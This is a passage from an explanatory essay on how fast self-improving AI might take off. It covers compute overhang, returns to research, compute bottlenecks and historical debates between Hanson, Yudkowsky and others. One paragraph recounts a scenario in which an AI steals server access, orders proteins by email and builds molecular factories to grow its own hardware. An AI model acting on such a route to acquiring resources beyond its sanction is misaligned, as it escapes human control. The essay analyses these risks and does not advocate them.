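The table shows how both cases develop, assuming hardware and software each become twice as good every two years, so that the number of copies doubles every year.

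| Years after the first system | Copies if software arrived late | Copies if the first system filled the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 | 2 million | 2 |
| 5 | 32 million | 32 |
| 10 | about 1 billion | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | about 1 million |

The overhang is equivalent to a twenty-year head start, but the doubling time is one year in both columns. An overhang by itself gives a single jump in the number of copies, because an AI can fill the available machines only once. After that, the number can grow only if somebody adds machines or reduces the computation each copy needs.

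The copies might of course do research and shorten the doubling time. Suppose the extra machines make software research a hundred times as fast, and the next doubling of software efficiency would otherwise have taken two years. It now takes about a week. What happens next depends on the returns to research, *r*:

- If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Software becomes 128 times as efficient in two and a half years, but the next doubling takes slightly longer than all the previous ones together.
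- If *r* is 2, the doublings get shorter, and the formula reaches infinity after 25 days instead of 6.8 years.

So if there is going to be a runaway, the overhang makes it much faster, but at *r* = 0.5 the overhang produces a burst that fades.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, suggested that extra hardware might also raise *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, just as Fermi's team raised *k* in their reactor by adding uranium bricks. An AI's improvements might be worth more when they apply to more machines. He compared this with a company paying $1 million to make everything it does 1 per cent better, which is a great investment if the company is worth $1 billion but a terrible one if it is worth $10 million.

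If the extra machines raise *k* from 0.9 to 0.99, the total number of improvements rises from 10 to 100 and the process still ends. If they raise it to 1.01, the total has no limit. A single jump in hardware could therefore start growth that continues after the jump is over. Yudkowsky worried about a careless group that gets exciting early results and then runs the same AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He saw very little way to estimate how likely this was. The system would also have to be close to the threshold already. He had written in 2008 that he would not fear Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

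He also described how an AI might use an overhang to reach its next source of growth. In his scenario, the AI buys or steals access to existing servers and becomes clever enough to predict protein structures. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, uses them to build molecular factories, and makes faster processors. The existing servers only have to keep it improving until the factories work.

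Part of this scenario happened in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program became able to predict the structures of most single proteins accurately, but no molecular factories followed. AlphaFold was a specialised program that wasn't designed to build any, so this doesn't refute the scenario. But it shows that manufacturing with proteins takes much more than predicting their structures, and an AI might use up its overhang before it got that far.

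### Would any computers be left over?

All these calculations assume that *A* is much larger than what the developers were already using, but there is good reason to doubt that. If computers are cheap and make AI better, developers will use more of them long before their AI reaches human level, especially since extra hardware can partly make up for bad software. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. If he is right, the first human-level system will probably use most of the hardware its developers can get.

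This objection applies to resources that people can exploit without an advanced AI, such as chips they can buy and text they can download, but not to money that only the AI could earn or computers that only the AI could break into. It also depends on the size of the project. Nine people in a basement might gain enormously from a large data centre, but a company that already has several has less to gain.

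Modern AI has an overhang that Sandberg did not allow for in his hardware-limited case. He assumed that developers would need nearly their whole computer to run the AI. Today they need it to train the AI, and running a single copy afterwards takes only a tiny part of it. The pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024) estimated in the post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that if something like a language model reaches AGI, the hardware that trained it will be able to run millions of copies at once.

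A rough calculation supports this, or at least something close to it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes about two. Suppose a model with *P* parameters learns from *D* tokens in *T* seconds. The cluster then performs 6*PD*/*T* operations per second during training. One copy that produces *s* tokens per second needs 2*Ps*. Dividing the cluster's speed by the needs of one copy gives

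*n* = 3*D* / (*Ts*).

*P* cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on the model's size. The table uses a 100-day training run. Ten tokens a second is about three times as fast as a person talks.

| Tokens in training | Copies at 10 tokens a second | Copies at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | about 350,000 | about 35,000 |
| 30 trillion | about 1 million | about 100,000 |

In practice, there would probably be fewer than 350,000 copies, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, as they spend more time fetching parameters from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, there would be 35,000 copies. Some systems also produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a copy that writes faster than a person talks may still work slowly. But even 35,000 copies is far more than the single copy in the hardware-limited case. So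 even if computers are scarce for training, there could be many more than are needed to run the trained system.

It's less clear how sudden a change this surplus would cause. Suppose the developers were already using the same chips to run 350,000 copies of their previous model. Replacing it with a new model of the same size would give them better copies, but not more of them. If each model is slightly better than the last, the benefit of the surplus arrives in small steps. There is a large jump only if the new model can do something important that the old one could not do at all, such as carry out a research project without help. A comment on AI Impacts' blog describes this case, in which nobody has some capability before a training run, and afterwards anybody with the model's parameters can run many copies that have it.

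The copies would also have to work in parallel. Sandberg argued that ten thousand researchers working for one year probably can't beat a thousand working on the same thing for ten. Many AI projects consist of experiments that each depend on the result of the one before, so 350,000 copies couldn't run them all at once. Using fewer, faster copies would shorten the thinking between experiments, but not the experiments themselves.

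### One term with several meanings

Some people have complained that "compute overhang" now means too many things to be useful, and that writers should either define it every time or stop using it. The main meanings are:

| Meaning | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Many copies at once | Enough computers for many copies exist when somebody finishes the software |
| Better algorithms | A new method gets much more out of the same computers |
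| Room to scale up | Developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger |
| Enough hardware already | Existing computers could run a human-level AI, given the right program |

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same situation. Suppose a company trains a human-level AI on every chip it can get, then runs 350,000 copies on those chips. There is a large overhang by the definition AI Impacts uses, but none if an overhang means room to scale up, because the company has no more chips for a larger training run.

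The last meaning in the table is the least useful. With a perfect program, a human-level AI might need very little hardware, so enough may already exist. But that doesn't help predict the next ten years without an estimate of how likely researchers are to find a program that good. A forecast also has to consider how much hardware one developer can use, which may be a small part of the world's supply.

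### Would a pause create an overhang?

In arguments about pausing AI development, the most important meaning of "overhang" is room to scale up. Suppose that for two years governments forbid training any model with more computation than today's largest, but the computing power available for a training run continues to triple every year. When the pause ends, a developer can train a model with nine times as much computation as the largest model from before the pause. Without the pause, developers would have trained a model with three times as much in between, and people could have learned from its problems. If algorithm research continues during the pause and also triples the value of each operation every year, the effective jump is 81-fold.

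Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made a related argument for reaching AGI sooner, which is that a smaller overhang would make the takeoff slower. The logic is the same as in Sandberg's late, sharp takeoff, except that the delay comes from a law rather than a missing insight. Sandberg considered several remedies for an overhang. He thought it would be very hard to remove the software obstacles early, and he doubted that anybody would want to slow hardware progress. He was more hopeful about developing brain emulation first, because more work on scanning and neuroscience would speed it up, but he warned that the neuroscience might stall and leave an overhang of its own.

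Opponents of this argument reply that chip production follows demand. Developers who can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, and chip makers then have less reason to build factories. If the available computing power grows by only 30 per cent a year during the pause, it will be about 1.7 times as large after two years, rather than nine times. This reply is stronger for a long pause than for a short one, because chips already ordered would still arrive and builders would still finish the data centres they had started. Developers would also keep buying chips to run their existing models for customers, unless the pause covered that too.

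Other things matter besides the size of the jump. In the example, the developer who trains a model with nine times as much computation after the pause could have trained the same model on the same date without a pause. Unless the pause increases chip production or speeds up research, it never makes AI more capable than it would otherwise have been. People lose the intermediate model but gain up to two years to prepare.

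Governments could recover some of the lost steps by raising the limit gradually. If they doubled the permitted computation every three months after the pause, developers would take nine to ten months to reach the ninefold increase. During that time, though, every large developer would own chips that could train a much more powerful model than the law allowed. Sandberg warned that a sudden breakthrough would give a strong advantage to whoever moved first and tempt developers to compromise on safety. A developer with partly idle chips would face much the same temptation.

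## Does growth stop when the available machines are fully used?

Once a new AI is using all the computers it can find, to keep growing it must get more work out of each machine or wait for someone to build more. Critics of fast takeoff have argued that software improvements soon stop producing large gains and that new machines arrive slowly.

### The ceiling on better programs

For any given task and computer, some program does the job with the fewest operations. If a program runs at 25 per cent of this best possible efficiency, its efficiency can double only twice, and then even a superintelligence can't improve it. At 1 per cent, it can double between six and seven times.

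A ceiling like this rules out infinite growth, but growth can still be fast until the ceiling is reached. Suppose the returns to research, *r*, are 2 and the first doubling takes two years. If there is room for only ten doublings, the system completes them in 6.6 years and stops at about a thousand times its initial efficiency. Without the ceiling, the formula would have reached infinity less than three months later.

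Gains usually shrink well before they reach the ceiling. Programmers gain most from choosing a good general method and less and less from tuning the details. About thirty years of compiler research, up to 2001, made typical programs only three to eight times as fast.

The usual reply is that each ceiling applies only to a narrowly defined task. A compiler has to carry out the program it receives, but a programmer who goes back to the original problem can replace the whole method. Better algorithms made LessWrong's production-planning problem 43,000 times as fast to solve in this way. Similarly, in AI, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is more than nine doublings, whereas someone who had found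 in 2019 that the chips were running at half their top speed might have predicted only one.

A new method for one part of a program may still achieve little. Suppose training uses half its computation on each of two steps, and an AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The total falls to 50.05% of what it was, so training is just under twice as efficient. Improving that step further would save almost nothing, so progress stalls until somebody improves the other one. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and think such spurts are likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others.

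There must also be a final ceiling on what a fixed set of chips can do by any method. Forethought sees no good reason why it should lie just above the first AI that can do all of AI research, partly because people learn with far less computation than AI systems use. Comparing Grok 4's training with 30 years of human life gives a rough idea of how much room this leaves for improvement. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the training used about 530 times as much computation, so matching the brain would take about nine doublings of efficiency. It would take about twelve with Moravec's estimate of 10^14, but only about one with Bostrom's upper figure of 2.5 × 10^17. More efficient learners than the brain may be possible, so these numbers don't establish a ceiling.

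### Machines that build machines

If the programs can't be improved any further, growth requires more hardware, and a chip factory takes years to build. The fastest alternative people on the lists discussed was the kind of nanotechnology associated with Drexler, in which assemblers like those in Clemmensen's scenario would also build copies of themselves.

Self-copying would greatly speed up manufacturing. If one gram of assemblers could copy itself once a day, there would be about a tonne after 20 days and a million tonnes after 40. The growth would only be exponential, but any shortage of computers would be very brief. Raw materials and energy would then limit growth. On the fortieth day alone, the assemblers would need about half a million tonnes of the right atoms and enough power to put them in place.

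In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, John Clark named nanotechnology as a separate path to the singularity and remarked that "you only need one path to go somewhere". Hanson asked why anyone expected discoveries to increase so rapidly. He said that Drexler had written extensively about nanotechnology and had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon it would come and how fast things would then change, but had not, as far as Hanson knew, defended them in public. Without a defended estimate of the copying time, the 40 days could as easily be 40 hours or 40 years. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler whose copying time could be measured.

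Finney raised a different worry, that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could take them in. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth.

### Hanson's investment model

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had already developed this point into an economic argument. For the previous few centuries, population had doubled about every 70 years, consumption per person every 35, and scientific progress every 15. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. Hanson asked what kind of technology could make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power.

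In his model, growth comes from capital, which includes machines, skills and anything else that helps make products. People can use capital to make things they want now or to make more capital. Technology determines the return each investment project can earn, and human impatience determines the return people require before they will fund it.

He argued that competition keeps a few spectacular projects from speeding up growth. If investors see that a project will pay extremely well in ten years, they race to start it first. They begin as soon as it pays an ordinary return, and the race uses up the extra value. Growth therefore depends on the return from the worst project that still gets funding, and a technology has to improve almost everything to raise that return.

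With his standard assumption about people's dislike of risk, the model reduces to two equations:

*y* = (*p* − *n*) / (*i* − *s*), and *g* = *sy* − *n*.

Here *y* is the yearly return on the worst project that gets funded, including its benefits to other people, and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. *p* is the rate at which people discount the future (3 per cent), *n* is population growth (1.4 per cent), and *i* is the share of a project's return that the investor keeps, which he set "somewhat arbitrarily" at a half. *s* is the share of capital that people use to make more capital.

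| Share of capital making more capital (*s*) | Return needed on the worst funded project (*y*) | Growth per person (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (his estimate for 1995) | 10% | 2% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

Growth becomes very fast as *s* approaches *i*, but only if the technology of the time yields high enough returns. For consumption to grow by 77 per cent a year, even the least attractive project funded must return 160 per cent a year.

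Hanson estimated that *s* had risen from 13 per cent of *i* in 1750 to 68 per cent in 1995. A straight line through his figures gets close to 100 per cent around 2150, so he thought existing trends might bring very fast growth in about a century and a half. The forecast is weak because it relies on four dates, and the growth figure for 1750 is very crude and comes from two countries. His argument about breadth is stronger. He wrote that even if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, the economy would gain little at first, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it.

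This is a good argument against expecting an explosion from cheaper computers alone. It is weaker when machines can do most human jobs, because labour goes into almost every product. For this reason, the economy's doubling time falls to months in Hanson's own model of machine intelligence. The 1998 paper is also about the world economy, but one company's AI might become far more capable while world output hardly changed.

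### Earning its keep

According to Tyler's *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, the AI writer J. Storrs Hall asked in a 2008 paper how much of its resources an AI could spend on improving itself if it also had to earn a living. Hall thought the share would be small and progress therefore slow. He also doubted that an AI would design its own hardware. Unless it was a hardware expert, it would do better to sell the work it did best and buy Intel's chips, which would also keep improving.

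Tyler agreed with the general conclusion but not with these reasons. A small share of a very large income can still pay for enormous amounts of research. An AI might start by buying chips from Intel, then find Intel's progress too slow and overtake it.

Under the growth formulas, Hall's first argument supports a longer timescale, but not an end to acceleration. Suppose an AI with *r* = 2 would reach infinity in 6.8 years if it did nothing but research. If it always spends only a tenth of its effort on research, everything takes ten times as long, so it would reach infinity in 68 years. That could turn a hard takeoff into a soft one, but each doubling would still take less time than the one before.

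Revenue can also speed up the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' fullest model, better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. They cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity 3.3-fold. So far, though, outside investors have funded most of this spending in advance. The chips also need data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

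### Measuring the returns to research

Even with this money, factories and power stations take years to build, while a change to a program can take effect in days. Most recent work is therefore about whether better software could sustain acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. In Forethought's simplest model, the answer depends on whether *r* is above 1 when AI systems take over all the research.

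Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, estimated *r* from the period when people did the work. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, across many kinds of algorithm, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year, while American employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. These rates give an *r* of 4, which Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat with great caution.

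Other fields give lower values. The table includes figures collected by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

These figures measure efficiency and leave out some other improvements. Better ways of prompting a model or connecting it to tools multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities may matter more than doing old tasks with less computing power. Eth and Davidson thought each of these might raise *r*, at most doubling it, and they settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

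They then reduced the estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for an AI with fixed hardware, because researchers made the past gains while their computers were getting faster. Each new scale of computing gave them new easy improvements to find, and on fixed hardware these would run out.

Some evidence suggests that this matters a great deal. Tadepalli describes a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without individual innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 from those that help equally at every scale. If future improvements also need ever larger training runs, software alone can't go far. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers looked for methods that work at large scales because they knew larger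 computers were coming, and would have looked for other methods if the supply of chips had been fixed.

The range of 0.5 to 2 covers very different outcomes. The table assumes the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, or roughly quadrupled each year.

| *r* | Efficiency one year after full automation |
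|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 times the starting level |
| 0.7 | 46 times |
| 1 | 4,096 times |
| 2 | infinite after 3.4 months |

Even at *r* = 0.5, the first year brings more than three times the usual gain. A measurement that put *r* clearly below 1 would therefore rule out runaway growth, but progress could still be much faster than usual in the first year.

Training time is another obstacle, since Ord's result implies that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut each run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computation into the new model.

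### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on computers, so limited computing power could hold up the work no matter how many of them there were.

Economists describe such cases with a production function, which gives the output from each combination of inputs. Let *L* be research labour, *K* the computing power available for experiments, and *F* the research they produce together. If both inputs have equal shares,

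*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *σ* = 0, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra computing. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. A high *σ* means careful thought can largely replace experiments.

Now suppose automation multiplies labour while computing stays the same.

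| *σ* | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times the research | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

With *σ* = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only twice as much research, and adding more achieves almost nothing. With *σ* = 2, the same increase in researchers produces 30 times as much research. Output always has a limit when *σ* is below 1, but the limit can be high. At *σ* = 0.9 it is 512 times the original output, so research might still grow dramatically before this kind of bottleneck stopped it.

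Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the conditions for a runaway depend on *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, acceleration requires *r* to be above 1, as in the simple formulas. If *σ* is exactly 1 and the shares are equal, *r* has to be above 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range. If *σ* is below 1, software can run away only if each discovery makes further discoveries so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could already have produced an explosion. They find that fairly implausible.

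### Two answers from the same data

They then tried to estimate *σ* at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, one for each company in each year it appears in the data. The method relies on companies responding to prices. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs should increase its computing per employee by *σ* per cent.

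When Whitfill and Wu counted computing in raw operations, they got a *σ* of 2.58, which made labour and computing look like good substitutes. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had increased their computing per employee by a larger factor than its relative price had fallen.

They also measured computing by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the companies' largest models. Operations had become cheaper, but the models had grown so fast that each experiment cost more. If operations fall in price by 30 per cent while the largest model needs four times as many, one full-size experiment costs 2.8 times as much. The companies kept paying these rising prices instead of replacing experiments with staff. This version gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero,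 which would mean that staff and experiments can't replace each other at all, like left and right shoes.

There is a reason to distrust each answer. If raw operations were the right unit, taking model size into account should have made no difference, but it changed the result completely. The experiment-based version depends on figures for research computing that Whitfill and Wu mostly didn't have. They took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research computing as on training, and applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. That ratio is 27 times as high, though the two figures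 may define research differently.

The disagreement is about whether AI research needs experiments at full size. Forethought points out that as software improves, a given experiment needs less computing, so fixed hardware can run more of them. But better software also makes the largest models more capable, and a full-size experiment still takes as much of the hardware as before. Researchers can often learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a constant saving, even a thousandfold one, doesn't change whether growth accelerates. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and nobody knows whether they would.

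### Is the loop strong enough now?

Research isn't fully automated yet, so we can't tell from *r* alone how today's AI affects it. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this effect using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. Each doubling of efficiency then takes twice as much research as the last, so the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research productivity, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

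Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. At the start of this period, AI was not clearly speeding up engineers' work. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research as a whole by as much. They conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain itself, but seems to be getting stronger.

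The bias makes the estimate too generous, and it still falls short, which strengthens the conclusion. But the gain per point could have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, it would have been enough. The result also depends on the assumed value of *r*. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve go up to tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to 2.1 and cut the required gain to about 7 per cent a point, below the estimated 9 per cent. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower and the required gain is higher.

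Tadepalli asks whether the loop would become self-sustaining as automation continued. He separates two kinds of progress that a single *r* combines. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per unit of computing. Growth runs away only if both improve fast enough.

Under his central assumptions, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited computing raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold. But if AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, the same computers are only spread over more tasks. The number of artificial researchers stays the same, and the problems keep getting harder.

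Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete. The evaluation organisation METR found that the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He calculates from the completion times of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. This assumes that the tasks represent AI research and that longer tasks are harder to automate. The second assumption may not hold for choosing what to study.

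Each kind of progress gets its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out computing for experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's lower value of *σ* is right, the prospects for an explosion are worse than his simulations imply.

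His result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' because a loop can be too weak now, while people still do much of the research, and become strong enough once AI does most of it. Both papers put *r* (for Tadepalli, the efficiency version) almost exactly at the dividing line, where a small error changes the answer.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most valuable missing number is how quickly AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli finds that knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his simulations lead to a runaway, more than all his other inputs combined. A runaway never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Prices of openly available models suggest that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, which gives an *r* of about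 1.4. If we count only the gains that don't depend on scale, efficiency improves by about 9 per cent a year, and *r* is about 0.1. AI companies could help settle this by testing their new methods at several scales, including small ones, and publishing the results.

A company could test whether the loop is already strong enough by randomly assigning successive models to its researchers and comparing how much progress they make. A one-point improvement in the model would have to raise their output by about 15 per cent if *r* is 1. The company would need to count completed research, because surveys and lines of code don't show whether the extra work led to better algorithms.

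Yearly records of how much computing each company used for experiments and for final training would replace Whitfill and Wu's constant ratio in estimates of the compute bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest experiments that give teams different amounts of labour and computing, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers and the same computers. Doubling is probably too small a change for that question. In the equal-shares formula, doubling labour raises output by 33 per cent if *σ* is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is 1, and 46 per cent if it is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. A hundred times the labour would multiply output by 2, 10 and 30 respectively. No company could hire that many people for a test, but it could give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another and the same computing budget for experiments.

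## Would takeoff be sudden or gradual?

Estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from the growth formulas alone whether a takeoff would be sudden. People on the mailing lists mostly argued from history. They disagreed over whether human intelligence, technology and AI research had advanced in leaps or small steps, and each side expected a self-improving machine to advance the same way.

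### Snaps and bottlenecks

On 8 September 1998, Yudkowsky predicted that a seed AI would develop in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", alternately racing ahead and getting stuck. He allowed that the machine might run slowly enough for people to watch a snap in slow motion, so "sharp" described the shape of its progress curve, not how long a snap would take.

He based his case partly on evolution, arguing that species stay much the same for long periods and then change suddenly. He called the rise of the Cro-Magnons (early modern humans in Europe) "a very sharp event". He accepted that small improvements had dominated human genetic evolution, but only for the past 50,000 years. He saw a similar pattern in the history of AI, with "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". The big wins he named were the speech program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks,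 the analogy-making program Copycat, and EURISKO, a program that searched for new rules of thumb. He made an exception for fields like voice recognition, which improved slowly because the principles were right but the computers were too weak.

If progress is this jumpy without any feedback, Yudkowsky asked, why would it become smooth once a machine starts improving itself?

His list of big wins is weak evidence, because it contains projects he admired and doesn't measure how much any of them improved performance. Today's leading systems descend from only one of the five, neural networks. Neural networks improved for decades as computers became more powerful, so they seem to fit his exception better than his rule.

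He also didn't rest his case on history. When asked for a stronger argument than analogy, he answered that he had designed the machine and this was how he thought it would work. Three days later, Yudkowsky wrote that the debate came down to either the dynamics of a specific AI or "battling analogies, which is basically unresolvable". Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's analysis was so opaque that people spent more time trying to understand it than discussing Vinge's. Both complaints were reasonable, since analogies had not settled the debate and nobody else could inspect a machine that existed only as one man's design.

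Vinge also leaned towards a sudden takeoff. In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, he ranked the possible futures from most to least probable, though he said it was foolish to bet. The most probable, he thought, was a very hard takeoff in a system spread over many small connected parts. The second was a future with no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Gradual routes, in which computers improve human minds or people and machines merge into a kind of superorganism, tied for third. He gave no probabilities, so he could have ranked a very hard takeoff first while giving it, say, a 30 per cent chance.

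### Many small steps

Hanson had been arguing the opposite since 1996. In a post to Clemmensen on 23 September 1996, he agreed that computers would probably keep doubling in capacity every 18 months, but he doubted that the pace depended much on how clever the researchers were. He argued that companies would hire many more researchers if extra people made a big difference, and would pay more for cleverness if that did. He thought good ideas were plentiful and the big expense was "the grunge work of trying them out", though intelligence helped a little to pick the ones that would work.

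The hiring argument is weaker than he suggested. A company pays the whole cost of an extra researcher, but its customers and rivals get much of the benefit, so it may hire too few even when research is very productive. Hiring also depends on what human researchers cost, and a company might use a thousand times as many if each one cost only as much as running a program.

Hanson's point about trying ideas out is stronger, and it is an early form of the compute bottleneck argument. If an idea takes one day to think of and nine days to test, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still needs just over nine days. Hanson expected AI to raise the productivity of mental labour faster than anything had before, but not to cause "a flash of super-accelerating growth".

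By 1998 he had also argued that the easy gains are made first and that growth comes from many small improvements across a whole economy. He thought people who had tried to write AI programs had learned the same lesson.

There is good evidence that improvements get harder to find. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites figures that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Hardware capacity kept doubling every two years only because the industry put far more people and money into research.

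The chip figures Thorstad uses to argue against an intelligence explosion can also be used to argue for one. Chip capacity doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times. Effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, so *r* for chips is about 5. Hanson was right that chips were getting harder to improve, but with an *r* of 5, doubling times would still shrink if computers took over all the research and nothing else slowed progress.

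Progress by small steps can also be fast. A thousand improvements of 1 per cent each multiply performance by about 21,000. At one a day they take less than three years, and at one a minute they take about 17 hours. John Clark raised this possibility on the list, asking what would happen if a billion small insights were needed but their rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why the rate would rise like that.

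### What Hanson and Sullivan expected instead

Hanson expected change to be gradual but still dramatic. On 7 September 1998, he objected to the idea that progress speeds up when the processors behind it, whether brains or computers, run faster. He argued that growth had sped up greatly from a hundred thousand years ago until a century ago, although brains ran no faster. In the last century, computers had become much faster, but the growth rate had hardly changed.

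Finney answered that computers might still have too little total power to matter, and that in a few decades they would have more than all human brains combined. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. He said the economy might double every two years if computers came to dominate it and kept improving at their current rate. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent a year and is 32 times as large after a decade. World output takes about 25 years to double, so Hanson's alternative to an explosion was growth roughly twelve times as fast as people are used to. His scenario also assumes that computers would keep improving at the same rate after they took over the work of improving computers, which Yudkowsky denied.

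Sullivan, who had pointed out that engineers already use each generation of chips to design the next, gave a reason to accept that assumption. In his "crude model", a person thinks of possible designs, evaluates them and remembers the results. People began to record some of the results on paper, and later used computers for much of the evaluating. He thought the obvious next step was for computers to think of designs too, but he saw no reason for it to be explosive when the earlier steps had not been.

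One reason takeoff could be sudden is that automating the last part of a job can speed it up far more than automating the earlier parts. Suppose thinking of designs, evaluating them and remembering them each take a third of a chip engineer's time. Even if a computer does two of these jobs instantly, the engineer can work only three times as fast. Once a computer does the third as well, no part of the design work has to wait for a person. Several harmless steps could therefore lead up to a much larger one, although testing and manufacturing the new chips would still take time.

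Sullivan also thought that superhuman intelligence had arrived long ago, as companies and markets. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Excel. He imagined people dissolving into a shared pool of thinking abilities while an economist saw only "a modest increase in GNP". So a change could be incomprehensible, as Vinge expected, and still look gradual in the statistics.

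### Can one project outgrow the world?

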